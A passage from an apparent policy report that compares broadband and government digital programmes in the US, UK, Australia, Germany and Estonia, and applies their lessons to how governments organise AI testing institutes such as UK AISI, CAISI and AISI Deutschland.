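The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency in charge, changed the rules in June 2025 under a new president. It dropped the preference for fibre so that satellite and wireless companies could compete on price, removed several other conditions, and told every state to hold a new round of bidding within 90 days. Louisiana had won approval for its final plan that January but had to start the bidding again.

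NTIA meant to review the new plans within 90 days of receiving them, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2026). Most were due in early September 2025. NTIA approved the first 18 on 18 November (NTIA, 2025), but only Louisiana could use its money that day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Commerce Department* (2025). By 9 February 2026 NTIA had approved 50 of the 56 plans from states and territories. It approved the last one, from Illinois, in late August, almost a year after the September deadline.

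After NTIA's approval, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, must also clear each award, and the state must sign an agreement before the money is released. In *The $42.45B BEAD Program Just Crossed The Finish Line On Approvals*, Klein (2026) counts 54 states and territories with NTIA's approval in late May 2026 and 52 that had completed the next two stages. That gap is small, so NIST's check does not seem to have been a serious bottleneck. Most of the waiting came earlier, in mapping, planning and the second round of bidding.

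States then have to sign contracts with internet companies and complete environmental and historic reviews before anyone can dig. Labour may be the next constraint, as Pew found that 41 states and the District of Columbia had named workforce problems as a possible barrier, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*. Companies have four years from receiving an award to offer service on the whole network, so one that received an award in late 2026 could finish on time in late 2030, nine years after Congress voted for the money.

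*With all BEAD Plans Approved* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the 56 plans cover 3.79 million homes and businesses at a cost of $18.19 billion. That is about $4,800 per location and only 43% of the original budget. At the end of September 2026, states were still waiting for NTIA to tell them what they could do with much of the rest, and a group of senators pressed the agency for an answer, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026).

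Some of the unused money will pay for broadband in places that the earlier rounds missed. NTIA announced in September that it would take applications, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). In November it sent states lists of locations that might qualify. State offices had about three months to hear and settle challenges to those lists, according to Neenan's *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (2026). BEAD was therefore repeating the mapping step for those addresses five years after the law passed.

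### The United Kingdom: one target met, another moved

Britain's earlier Superfast programme largely met its goal of giving 95% of homes and businesses access to at least 24 megabits per second by the end of 2017. National coverage reached that level at about that time, although the programme had missed an earlier date for covering 90% of premises. It helped that in most places the builders only had to run fibre to a cabinet in the street, and the existing copper telephone wire carried the signal the rest of the way. BT, the former state telephone company, already owned most of those cabinets and wires and won nearly all the main contracts.

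Its successor, the £5 billion Project Gigabit, is harder to deliver. It requires speeds of one gigabit (1,000 megabits) per second, about 40 times the Superfast minimum. Copper telephone wire can't carry that over any useful distance, so builders usually have to run a new line to every home, in the areas that are most expensive to reach.

Ministers have revised the wider coverage target several times. In 2019 Boris Johnson's government promised gigabit broadband for everyone by 2025. A year later it cut the target to at least 85% of premises, and then set a goal of 99% by 2030. In June 2025 the government gave 2032 as the date for reaching 99%, according to Full Fact (2026), a fact-checking charity.

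Project Gigabit's reported completion rate rose during 2026 partly because the plan shrank. By February 2026 suppliers had connected 215,380 of a planned 1,023,310 premises, or 21%, according to ISPreview's *Feb 2026 Contract Delivery Progress for UK Project Gigabit Broadband Rollout* (2026). By August they had connected 296,770, which ISPreview's *August 2026 Contract Progress of UK Project Gigabit Broadband Rollout* (2026) gives as 35% of a planned total that had fallen to 846,770. Against the February plan, the August share would have been 29%, so about six of the 14 percentage points of increase came from the smaller plan.

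A smaller plan isn't necessarily a failure. A company may have decided to build without a subsidy, or a supplier may have pulled out. The government may also have postponed some premises. Building Digital UK, which runs the programme, cautions in its release *June 2026* (2026) that its contract figures can leave out premises whose inclusion it has deferred. The totals alone do not show which of these happened.

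Suppliers connected about 13,600 premises a month between February and August. At that rate, they would finish the remaining 550,000 around the beginning of 2030, well before the new national deadline. In the latest month they connected 9,260, and at that pace they would finish in mid-2031.

Contract figures also leave out the agency's other schemes, such as vouchers that help residents pay for a connection. According to ISPreview's *BDUK Publish Annual 2026 UK Gigabit Broadband Rollout Progress Report* (2026), the agency had paid for coverage of 1.42 million premises by spring 2026 across all its gigabit schemes. But commercial companies have done most of the work that took gigabit coverage to about 90% of the country. The government could reach its national target with help from companies it does not pay, even if its own contracts ran late.

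Superfast bought a cheaper upgrade to a network that mostly existed. Project Gigabit came later and was run by a more experienced agency, but it still had to move its dates because the task had changed. Comparing the two programmes is therefore not a clean test of how capable British officials were.

### Australia: changing the design midway

Australia avoided the long chain of grant applications by setting up a state-owned company, NBN Co, in 2009 to build a national network. The original plan was to run fibre to almost every home. After the 2013 election, a new government switched to a mix of technologies that reused old telephone and television cables, which it expected to be quicker and cheaper.

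A review soon put the cost of the mixed network at A$41 billion, up from the A$29.5 billion the governing parties had estimated that April. Utility Magazine's *NBN releases strategic review findings* reports that the review also found the new government could not meet its own goal of fast broadband nationwide by 2016. The Canberra Times' *NBN customers face higher prices or poorer internet connection audit warns* reports that the project's cost had reached A$51 billion by the time the government's infrastructure adviser warned that the mixed design would leave some customers with higher bills or poorer service.

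The country then returned to fibre for some of the same homes. According to ANAO, the national audit office, the government agreed in 2022–23 to put another A$2.4 billion into extending full fibre to 1.5 million more premises by December 2025. The mixed design may still have been cheaper than fibre everywhere from the start, so the whole increase can't be blamed on the switch. But those 1.5 million premises needed a second round of work, which the original design was meant to avoid.

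### Were the checks worth the delay?

Officials can reasonably defend slow programmes. A good map stops them from subsidising homes that already have fast internet. Asking companies about their plans stops officials from paying for something the market was about to provide. Competition should lower prices, and paying on completion protects taxpayers from companies that take the money and never build.

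Releasing money without such checks can produce services that few people use. This happened in Germany, where federal auditors complained that a ministry had funded online services this way. The Superfast programme was easier to procure partly because one company could win almost every contract, but that left the government with little competition to hold down prices.

BEAD has the largest claimed saving. NTIA's *Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth Announces 50 BEAD Final Proposals Approved* (2026) credits the agency's 2025 rule changes with saving $21 billion, about half the programme's budget. Better competition probably produced some of that saving, but the changes also altered what the money buys. Satellites will now serve 22% of the locations and fibre 63%, so the agency is partly comparing the prices of different products. Plans also kept changing during the review. Fierce Network's *NTIA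 signs off on Illinois BEAD final proposal* reports that the mix of technologies in Illinois shifted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Even if the full $21 billion is a real saving, it doesn't justify the whole delay. The bidding round that produced it was supposed to take 90 days. If its rules had been in place from the beginning, states could have had the same competition and chosen companies only once.

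The German masts are stronger evidence against the defence, because the checks were slow and still failed to prevent waste. The state-owned company verified at the start that no operator planned to build at the chosen locations. Running the grant programme has cost €40.4 million. When the projects ran late and coverage improved, the company extended every grant without checking whether the mast was still necessary. The auditors now think the digital ministry could save at least €100 million by dropping masts that the country no longer needs to meet its targets.

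The ministry replies that the targets were minimums, and that the last 0.02 percentage points of households are hard to reach because they are in thinly populated areas. That is a fair point on behalf of the people who still have no signal, but a weaker argument for paying for more than 250 masts when work on most of them has not begun five years after the programme started.

The checks on maps and private plans therefore seem worth keeping, but their results go out of date. If approval takes a year, a government can end up subsidising broadband for homes that no longer need the subsidy, so faster approval also helps prevent waste. The amount of fraud these programmes avoided is unknown and would be hard to measure.

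### What carries over to AI testing

A testing body doesn't need permits to dig up roads, and it can recruit staff, rent computing power and negotiate with developers at the same time. Small delays should therefore add up less than they do in broadband.

Some of the work still has to happen in order. Suppose a new body waits three months for its budget to become available, takes six months to hire and vet its specialists, and then spends five months building a test network, as UK AISI did for Zero Energy. It would get no results from that network until at least 14 months after the government announced the money. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February 2026, the cyber capabilities of frontier models would have doubled about three times by then.

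Delays do more damage in AI testing than in broadband. A fibre line that arrives 14 months late still works as intended, but a test designed for last year's models may be too easy to reveal anything about the new ones. Developers also may not wait for the results, as OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra showed.

An announced budget is therefore little evidence that a government can test anything. The £360 million reported for UK AISI shows what British ministers decided to spend, while the institute's four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence of capacity. Similarly, the opening of AISI Deutschland shows that Germany has decided to test advanced AI, but it would take completed evaluations of unreleased models to show that it can.

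## What did successful digital programmes do differently?

Split responsibility, rigid purchasing rules and a lack of skilled staff all appear in accounts of stalled programmes. If these problems are just as common in successful programmes, they can't explain the difference in results. The UK offers an unusually close comparison because one organisation there ran both a widely praised project and a failed one in the same decade.

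The British government set up the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2011 inside the Cabinet Office, its central coordinating department. GDS built GOV.UK, a single website that replaced those of separate departments and agencies. It also built GOV.UK Verify, a service for proving identity online, which attracted far fewer users and saved far less money than planned.

| | GOV.UK | Verify |
|---|---|---|
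| Mandate | Departments had to move unless they won an exemption | Ministers approved a common service, but departments could keep their own |
| Team | 15 people for the first version | GDS staff, plus seven companies that checked identities |
| Purchasing | GDS built it, with some small suppliers | GDS paid the companies for each identity they confirmed |
| Dates | Launched October 2012; last agency moved December 2014 | Public trials from October 2014; closed in 2023 |
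| Cost | £261,000 for the first version; full cost unknown | At least £154 million by September 2018 |
| Outcome | Over 1,800 sites closed; over £60 million saved in 2013–14 | 3.6 million users by February 2019; the target was 25 million by 2020 |

The Verify figures come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019), except for the closing year, which comes from its *Managing digital identity* (2026). The GOV.UK figures come from the Cabinet Office's *Quarterly report on open Government Websites* and the Economics Observatory's *The UK government's digital transformation*, a retrospective by Tom Loosemore, who led the project.

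The full cost of GOV.UK is unknown because GDS did not split its staff costs by programme until 2016, according to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017). GDS's budget for the four years to March 2015 was about £209 million, which also paid for other work. The savings were large compared with what the old sites had cost. All central government websites together cost just under £108 million to run in 2011–12, according to Computer Weekly's *First departmental sites move to Gov.uk*.

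### Why departments had to use GOV.UK

In 2010 the British government ran more than 2,500 public websites, by Loosemore's count. Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur, reviewed them and recommended a single site, run by a central team with power over every department's online services. Francis Maude, the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, then persuaded fellow ministers to give up their departments' sites. The 2012 Budget committed the government to publishing all its information on GOV.UK, as the Government Digital Service's *Story 2012* records.

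A department that wanted to keep a separate site had to apply for permission. An official review listed 820 sites in 2010, and a year later only 134 had even temporary approval to stay, according to the Cabinet Office's *Hundreds of government websites closed* (2011). The Government Digital Service (GDS) could also block new sites. It stopped the energy department from launching one for the Green Deal, a home energy-saving scheme, according to UKAuthority's *Big savings claimed for Government Digital Service*. Once GOV.UK had replaced one of the biggest sites, the old site closed and its visitors were redirected to GOV.UK.

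Departments also gained financially by moving to GOV.UK. The Treasury let them keep whatever they saved by closing their own websites, and the Cabinet Office paid for GOV.UK. By contrast, German towns often had to pay to run the online services they were supposed to reuse. In *Can AI Adoption Succeed Without Digital Infrastructure?*, Dacombe credits political will and the centre's power over departments' IT. That seems right but incomplete, since departments with shrinking budgets had a good reason to cooperate anyway.

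Having something to show early also helped GDS. The 15-person team built a rough public version in 12 weeks, and Loosemore says this gave ministers enough confidence to approve a budget for the next one.

Even with all these advantages, GOV.UK was late. The Budget had promised a single site by the end of 2012. The official timetable in the Cabinet Office's *First departmental websites migrate to GOV.UK* (2012) gave the last agencies until March 2014, but they finished in December 2014. In 2017 the Government Digital Service formed a new team to close old government sites that were still online, according to its *Transition* (2017). A missed deadline is therefore weak evidence that a programme has failed.

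### Why departments could avoid Verify

Someone who wanted to use Verify first chose a company, such as Barclays, Experian or the Post Office. The company checked the person's details against passport and driving licence data and its own sources, such as credit histories. If the person passed these checks, the company issued a login. The government department then had to find that person in its own records before it could provide the service. GDS used companies because it wanted to avoid creating a single database of users and hoped to start a market in identity checks.

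GDS and the Cabinet Office did not make departments use Verify early on. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), kept an older login called Government Gateway alongside Verify, because Verify could not handle businesses or accountants acting for their clients. By February 2019, 11 of the 19 services that used Verify also offered another way to log in online. HMRC estimated that only 4% of its customers used Verify.

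GDS had expected the companies' prices to fall as more people signed up for Verify, but too few did, and the service stayed expensive. GDS paid the companies about £22 on average for each new identity at the standard level of checking, and planned to charge departments £1.20 a year for each user. HMRC paid its bills, but six other departments and agencies had not paid the £2 million they owed between them, and at least one of the invoices had gone to the wrong address.

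Forcing every department to use Verify as it then worked would have spread its problems. Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit, comes close to a test of this, because it had no other online identity check. The welfare department had planned for 90% of claimants to prove their identity through Verify, but only 38% could. It expected checking the rest by hand to cost about £40 million over ten years. The agency that pays farm subsidies had also tried Verify, but went back to its own registration system when farmers struggled to use Verify.

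A mandate would have helped more if GDS had first found out what departments needed. The National Audit Office concluded in 2017 that GDS had never fully analysed how existing services identified their customers or stored data about them. That mattered because a department that knows an applicant is John Smith still has to work out which John Smith in its records he is. At the driver licensing agency, 8.3% of people who had successfully set up a Verify account still couldn't access the service because their details did not match the agency's records.

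Verify was a harder project than GOV.UK. GDS could move a page of text to GOV.UK without touching the systems behind it, whereas Verify had to work with old records that every department kept differently. Some of the difference in results must come from this and not from how GDS managed the two projects.

With that caution, the three suspected causes fare differently:

- The mandate is the clearest contrast, since departments had to give up their websites but could keep their logins.
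- Purchasing played a part in Verify's failure, though not because rigid rules slowed GDS down. Its contracts assumed a number of users that GDS had no power to deliver.
- A skills shortage explains little. GDS had 653 staff by March 2016, far more than when it built GOV.UK, and government reviewers called Verify "an innovative technical success" in 2017. GDS did rely heavily on temporary staff, who made up 41% of its workforce in early 2016, so the shortage may have hurt in ways the reviewers missed.

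GDS also continued Verify for too long. In April 2016 Verify had about half the users that GDS had forecast six months earlier. All five business cases for Verify and its predecessor nevertheless concluded that the work was worth continuing. By 2019 GDS had cut its estimate of the benefits for the four years to March 2020 from £873 million to £217 million, and the auditors could not confirm even the lower figure. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in *Government flagship digital identification system failing its users* (2019) that Verify had not been value for money.

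### Is Verify's successor doing better?

GDS started work on GOV.UK One Login, the replacement for Verify, in 2021. People now prove their identity through a government app, by answering security questions online, or at a post office, instead of choosing a company to verify them. In February 2026 GDS added questions drawn from benefits records to help people who can't use the app, according to the Government Digital Service's *How GDS and DWP worked together to improve GOV.UK One Login* (2026). The companies behind Verify had no access to such records.

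One Login has spread much further than Verify, which had 27 services and almost 10 million accounts when it closed. In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that One Login had 227 services and had confirmed over 15 million identities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026). The number of services is uncertain, because GDS had written of "more than 120" in January. If the minister's count is comparable with earlier ones, the UK took 15 years to return to the 227 public services that Government Gateway served at its peak in 2011, before the government began withdrawing them to make way for Verify.

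HMRC is again the hardest department to bring into One Login. People used their Government Gateway accounts 435 million times in the year to March 2025. After three years of joint work with GDS, HMRC began sending some first-time users to One Login in February 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK One Login for HMRC* (2026). The National Audit Office reports that plans for businesses and accountants are still unclear. The same gap helped keep HMRC away from Verify. The health service's login, which has more than 45 million registered users, is not connected to One Login.

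One Login is also behind its original schedule. GDS had planned to bring 145 services onto it by 2025, but in August 2025 only 80 were live and another 100 were in testing, according to Biometric Update's *One Login 3 years from completion as UK govt assessment flashes amber*. Government reviewers had warned that the programme lacked the capacity to meet its goals. In July 2026 ministers dropped a separate plan for a government-issued digital identity and moved GDS from the science and technology department to the culture and digital department. One Login is a clear improvement on Verify, but it hasn't yet replaced the logins that most people use for tax and health.

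### How Estonia connects authorities without merging them

GOV.UK succeeded by taking websites away from departments. Estonia has shown that a programme can also succeed if authorities keep their own systems but have to connect them in the same way.

Every Estonian authority runs its own databases. X-Road, a data exchange platform dating from 2001, lets one authority request information from another's database. The police, for instance, can get information from the tax authority or the business registry, according to e-Estonia's *X-road*. Each ministry controls access to its own database, and there is no common pool of data that could fail or leak all at once, according to GovInsider's *Estonia's X-Road*. The design was partly a response to a 1996 scandal in which a government contractor combined personal data from several official sources and offered it for sale, according to Wikipedia's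 *X-Road*.

Estonia's Public Information Act requires state databases to exchange data through a shared layer. It also prohibits separate databases for collecting the same data, and requires authorities to ask people for a piece of information only once. Where one database is the official source of a fact, others have to rely on it.

Suppose a town needs a benefit applicant's address, and a national register already holds it. The town requests the address from that register through X-Road. It may not set up its own register or send the applicant another form, and the authority that runs the national register remains responsible for it.

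The Act also requires agencies to enforce these rules before a database opens. The Information System Authority, the data protection inspectorate and the statistics office must approve its technical documentation. The Information System Authority then checks that the database meets the requirements before registering it, and supervises its connection to the shared layer.

Another clause deals with a problem that delayed Germany's online services, where each town had to connect its own specialist software. When the Estonian state gives local authorities a task that requires a database, whoever is in charge of the database must provide the central technology for it, so towns don't have to build the system themselves.

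This suggests that Germany struggled less because it had many authorities than because they were free not to connect. But the law alone can't explain X-Road's success, because the Act's chapter on databases took effect in 2008, about seven years after X-Road launched. Many authorities may have joined because it was useful. Despite this success, Estonia scored below the EU average for security and privacy in a 2022 assessment, according to the European Commission's *DPA Factsheets 2023 Estonia* (2023).

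### How often do IT projects go badly wrong?

Famous successes and failures are weak evidence of how the average project turns out. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, about half of them in US federal agencies. For 4,677 of these, the paper compares the final cost with the estimate. The median ratio of final to estimated cost was 1.0, so a typical project cost about what its managers had expected, but the average ratio was 1.8. In the public sector, the median was also 1.0 and the average was 2.1.

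One large overrun can raise the average well above the median. If nine out of ten projects cost exactly what their managers expected and the tenth costs nine times its estimate, the median ratio of actual to estimated cost is 1.0 and the average is 1.8.

The real projects follow a similar pattern. Only 495 of the 4,677, or about 11%, cost more than twice their estimate, but some of those cost far more. The worst was a small software job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that these large overruns fit a power law, in which the share of the 495 projects that cost more than *x* times their estimate is roughly (*x*/2)^−1.3. By that formula, about 41% of projects that cost more than twice their estimate also cost more than four times their estimate, and about 41% of those cost more than eight times. If the overruns followed a bell curve, the share would shrink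 much faster at each doubling.

The same formula implies that projects in this group cost almost nine times their estimate on average. They are only a ninth of the projects but would account for about half of the overall average of 1.8. Without them, the average would be close to 1.0.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the extreme cases arise because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so one fault causes others. Their computer simulation showed that such chain reactions can produce this pattern of costs. The simulation doesn't prove that real overruns happen this way, but the explanation fits the contrast between the two British projects. If one agency's pages were late in moving to GOV.UK, the rest of the site still worked. Verify needed the companies' checks and the departments' records to work together every time.

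These figures also suggest that rigid procurement rules alone are not enough to cause disaster. Most of the public projects in the sample were American federal ones, which all have to follow federal purchasing rules, and half of them still cost about what was estimated or less. The rules may cause delays or poor results that a comparison of costs doesn't show.

Cost is an incomplete measure of failure. GDS expected to spend £212 million on Verify in the four years to March 2020. By September 2018 it had spent £154 million in total, including spending before that period, so Verify might have looked well controlled on cost alone even though few people used it. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects, and only 29 of the 367 companies approached agreed to share their data. The true share of projects that go badly wrong is probably well above 11%.

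### How much can so few cases show?

Two British projects and one Estonian system are too few to show which cause matters most. People study GOV.UK and X-Road because they succeeded, and governments may have tried the same methods elsewhere without anyone writing about it. Loosemore was also an insider who gave his account knowing that GOV.UK had succeeded. Decisions that look bold in it might have looked reckless if the project had failed.

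Estonia is an especially uncertain model for larger countries. It has only about 1.4 million people, and Germany's constitution could make it hard to impose the same duty on German towns. Estonia also began connecting its databases in 2001, so its authorities have had a quarter of a century to get used to the system.

Other countries also use different arrangements, and none is clearly best. The National Audit Office found that Singapore's government issues digital identities itself, while people in Norway and Sweden mostly use ones that banks provide. The bank-provided identities spread widely, partly because people can use them for both banking and public services. Governments may have less need to compel people to use a service if it is useful enough.

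A strong mandate isn't enough either, since German federal authorities were slow to put even their own services online. The cases suggest only that a shared system must work for the authorities meant to use it, and that those authorities then need a duty or a good reason to give up their own systems.

For AI testing, that conclusion applies most directly to relations within government. A prime minister could order a cyber agency to share its experts with a testing body, or a finance ministry could make the agency's funding depend on sharing them. GDS had that kind of power over departments' websites. Such power would not have helped with a private company, and a testing body can't switch off a developer's model the way GDS switched off old websites.

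## Does dividing responsibility among several bodies weaken AI testing?

Germany's online services stalled partly because thousands of authorities shared the work and many could decline to do their part. AI testing involves far fewer bodies, but governments still divide it. Germany runs its institute through two agencies and two ministries. In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 told national security agencies to set up their own assessments of new models, although CAISI was already testing them.

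Whether dividing responsibility weakens testing depends on what a government has divided. "Fragmentation" can mean that several bodies do the same work, that nobody is responsible for a task, or that the people who understand a model have no say in what the government does about it. Duplicated work takes extra time and money, though a second team may catch what the first one missed. If nobody is responsible for a task, it doesn't get done, and the government may not notice until an emergency. If officials make decisions without their own experts, even excellent tests have no effect on what the government does.

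Of the problems with dividing responsibility, duplication has so far done less visible damage than the others. Germany's main weakness is that nobody is clearly required to act on a test result. In the US, the testers had little influence when the government blocked two models in June.

| | Germany | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses frontier models | AISI Deutschland, built on two existing agencies | CAISI, plus national security agencies for cyber capabilities | UK AISI |
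| Who the testers answer to | Digital and interior ministries | NIST, within the Commerce Department | A government department, with close links to the prime minister |
| Who can act against a model | EU AI Office | Commerce Department, through export controls | Not UK AISI |

### How Germany opened an institute in 12 weeks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Germany signed a statement supporting AI safety institutes, then did little about it. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, Fox and Leicht (2025) complained in March 2025 that Germany and Italy were the only signatories still outside the international network of institutes. They argued that Germany could not count on the British or Americans to share their findings in time. According to Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, the subject reached a wider public only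 when Germans began to debate whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against the country's banks.

On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council, a committee of ministers chaired by the chancellor, decided to set up AISI Deutschland. The institute opened in Berlin 12 weeks later, on 31 August. The government managed this by using existing agencies instead of creating a new organisation. In its first phase the institute is "virtual" and draws on people and equipment at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which is the national cybersecurity agency, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecoms and energy networks. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the digital ministry said in early August that this core was already at work, so the opening mainly announced work that had already begun.

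The best argument for starting this way is that it is faster. A permanent institute needs a legal form, a budget and a home, and German politicians disagree about some of these. Meanwhile, staff at the two agencies have begun exchanging technical knowledge with counterparts in France, the UK and the EU AI Office, and a permanent institute could take over those contacts.

The drawback is that nobody outside the government knows quite what the institute will become. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, but the two agencies then took on other safety risks. In August the digital ministry announced that a second phase would widen the range of subjects the institute covers and increase its capacity. The ministry also wants the institute to study the opportunities of advanced AI and pass security findings to businesses and civil society. The announcement gave no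 budget or number of staff positions, and the two ministries did not answer questions about them, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026).

Pralle and colleagues think this uncertainty could put developers off. A company deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model wants to know whether the recipient is a scientific partner or a future regulator. The government has since said plainly that the institute won't regulate, which addresses the most serious worry, but the breadth of the institute's remit is still undecided.

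The government chose Berlin for the institute's first phase to keep it close to the ministries it advises. Saarland had offered to cover the rent for a time if the institute came to Saarbrücken, Bavaria had campaigned for Munich, and members of parliament had proposed Dresden and Darmstadt. Saarland's economy minister said he would have preferred one decision covering the whole institute, and that the state would try again for the second phase.

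Germany has long spread federal institutions around the country, often for good regional reasons. But a second site could split a small team of specialists, separating the people who run the tests from those who explain the results to ministers. Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin for the second phase too, mainly because it is close to government and appeals to recruits. They are probably right, although Saarbrücken's computer science institutes would make it a serious choice if the job were only research.

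### Can an enforcer also be a trusted tester?

On 29 July 2026, shortly before AISI Deutschland opened, BNetzA took on a very different job as Germany's main authority for enforcing the EU AI Act. It now checks certain AI systems in sensitive areas such as staff management, critical infrastructure and education, receives complaints about breaches, and coordinates the other German authorities involved (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

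Germany divides responsibility for supervising AI among many bodies. The financial regulator BaFin remains responsible for finance, and the states' media authorities for media. The government's February draft also left education and social services to 16 state authorities, according to KI Bundesverband's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), an industry association's summary for its members. The law as it took effect lets states hand supervision of AI systems to BNetzA. Each EU country was supposed to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, according to the draft published by the Deutscher Bundestag, so Germany was almost a year late.

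That is a closer parallel to Germany's trouble with online services than anything at AISI Deutschland, since it involves the same mix of federal and state bodies. But it concerns the supervision of products that use AI, while testing what a frontier model can do doesn't require agreement among the 16 states.

BNetzA's double role does affect testing. The European Commission supervises the companies that make general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but BNetzA can ask the Commission to use its powers against such a company when BNetzA needs this for its own enforcement work. A developer might fear that a weakness it had voluntarily shown to AISI Deutschland would be included in one of those requests.

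BSI faces a similar difficulty because it has enforcement powers in information security. In October its president, Claudia Plattner, called the AI industry's voluntary commitments inadequate, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026). She may well be right, but her agency also helps run an institute that can test unreleased models only if those companies provide them voluntarily.

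Pralle and colleagues suggest that AISI Deutschland could share only general findings with BSI and BNetzA and withhold anything about a particular developer. That could work once the institute has its own staff, but it is hard to see how it could work now, while the institute consists of parts of BSI and BNetzA. Until then, the agencies could at most keep their testers and files separate from their enforcement teams and tell developers exactly how they do it.

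The case for separation is sensible but rests more on reasoning than on experience. Pralle and colleagues give no example of a developer refusing a tester because it worked alongside an enforcer. They also concede that access to unreleased models may be hard to get anyway, citing recent reports about UK AISI, which has no enforcement powers. France will provide a useful comparison because its institute is not a separate legal entity and brings together four existing organisations, one of which contributes expertise in regulation. If French testers get early access to frontier models on the same terms as the British, German worries about BNetzA will look exaggerated.

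### Would an independent institute be better?

The government told parliament in July 2026 that it could not yet say what permanent legal form the institute would take. The most popular proposal is a GmbH, a limited company, owned solely by the federal government. Bitkom, the German digital industry's main association, argues for this in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), as do Fox and Leicht. The proposal is modelled on SPRIND, a federal company that funds risky inventions and has its own law.

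Such a company would be independent of BSI and BNetzA but not of the government, which as sole shareholder would appoint the director and could give instructions and demand information. The company could have more freedom over pay and budgets than an ordinary authority, but only if parliament passed the necessary exemptions. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public authority could be given similar freedoms, so a GmbH may be a convenient solution but not the only one.

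Bitkom also wants the digital ministry to take the lead, with the chancellery and the interior and defence ministries involved. At present the digital and interior ministries share responsibility. This could easily work until they disagree. If testers found a serious weakness in a popular model, for example, one ministry might want to warn the public while the other wanted to keep quiet until the developer had fixed it. The dispute might then have to go to the chancellor, which could take longer than the test did.

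A single lead ministry would settle such disputes faster, but the other ministry might lose interest. That matters because BSI, which has cyber specialists, belongs to the interior ministry's side of government. An agreement that let the digital ministry decide and required BSI to lend specialists would avoid this, but Bitkom's paper doesn't go into such detail.

### Who has to act on a German test result?

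The German plan has a bigger gap, which neither a company nor a lead ministry would fill. When the institute opened, Germany had not settled the questions Wählisch raises: which authority could demand that a developer fix a problem, at what point BSI, BNetzA or the EU AI Office would have to be told, and when the public should be told.

If AISI Deutschland found that an unreleased model could break into hospital networks without human help, it could tell its two ministries and the developer, and BSI could help hospitals prepare. Only the EU AI Office could act against the developer. But telling the AI Office would mean giving an enforcer confidential information that the developer had shared voluntarily, which an independent institute is supposed to avoid.

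If Germany's institute never passes its findings to an enforcer, developers can ignore them without consequences, but if it always does, developers may stop offering their models. A reasonable compromise would be to agree with developers beforehand on a short list of findings so dangerous that the institute must report them to the AI Office, and to keep the rest confidential. Developers would still take a risk by offering their models, but they would know which findings would be reported.

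The government seems aware that it may lack the powers it would need in an emergency. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the institute will also examine laws for crises. That work would be most useful if finished before the first alarming test result.

Some models may also fall outside every institution's remit. Pralle and colleagues mention genome language models, which process genetic sequences roughly as a chatbot processes text and could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose ones with "systemic risk", so a specialised model might escape them. The Act also defines that risk by its effect on the EU market, and the AI Office has no mandate for national security, so a German body would need to be responsible for any threat that mainly concerned Germany.

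This gives AISI Deutschland a good reason to look beyond chatbots, but not at everything. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want the institute to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment and healthcare as well. Bitkom wants to leave these to the bodies that already deal with them. Its members would benefit from a narrower institute, but its argument is persuasive on this point, because BNetzA already supervises certain AI systems used to manage workers. A small institute's time is better spent on testing dangerous biological models, unless somebody else is already doing so.

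### A second American testing programme

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, directs a small group of national security officials to build a classified benchmark, a secret set of standard tests to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary.

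The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, both sets the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside could catch a mistake. It recommends that the defence department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure premises and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

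The federation admits that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers both manageable. Time could be the harder of the two to find, since the whole window is at most 30 days. But UK AISI needed only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on a network it had built in advance, so a prepared assessor could probably finish within the window.

The order is a rare case of too few bodies doing a task. On paper it also creates duplication, because CAISI tests frontier models for cyber risks under its own agreements with developers. Outsiders can't tell whether the two teams would ask a company for the same model in the same month or divide the work sensibly. The White House had finalised the testing framework by 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The Information reported that the administration was still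 refusing to release information about it in early November.

On 4 October, Trump then announced another body, a federal AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. A single coordinator could help if Clayton has the authority to tell the NSA and the Commerce Department who should test what. Without that authority, the task force would only add to the many bodies already involved. It also gives an intelligence official the leading role, whereas the Commerce Department had named CAISI as industry's main contact for testing.

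### When the testers had little say

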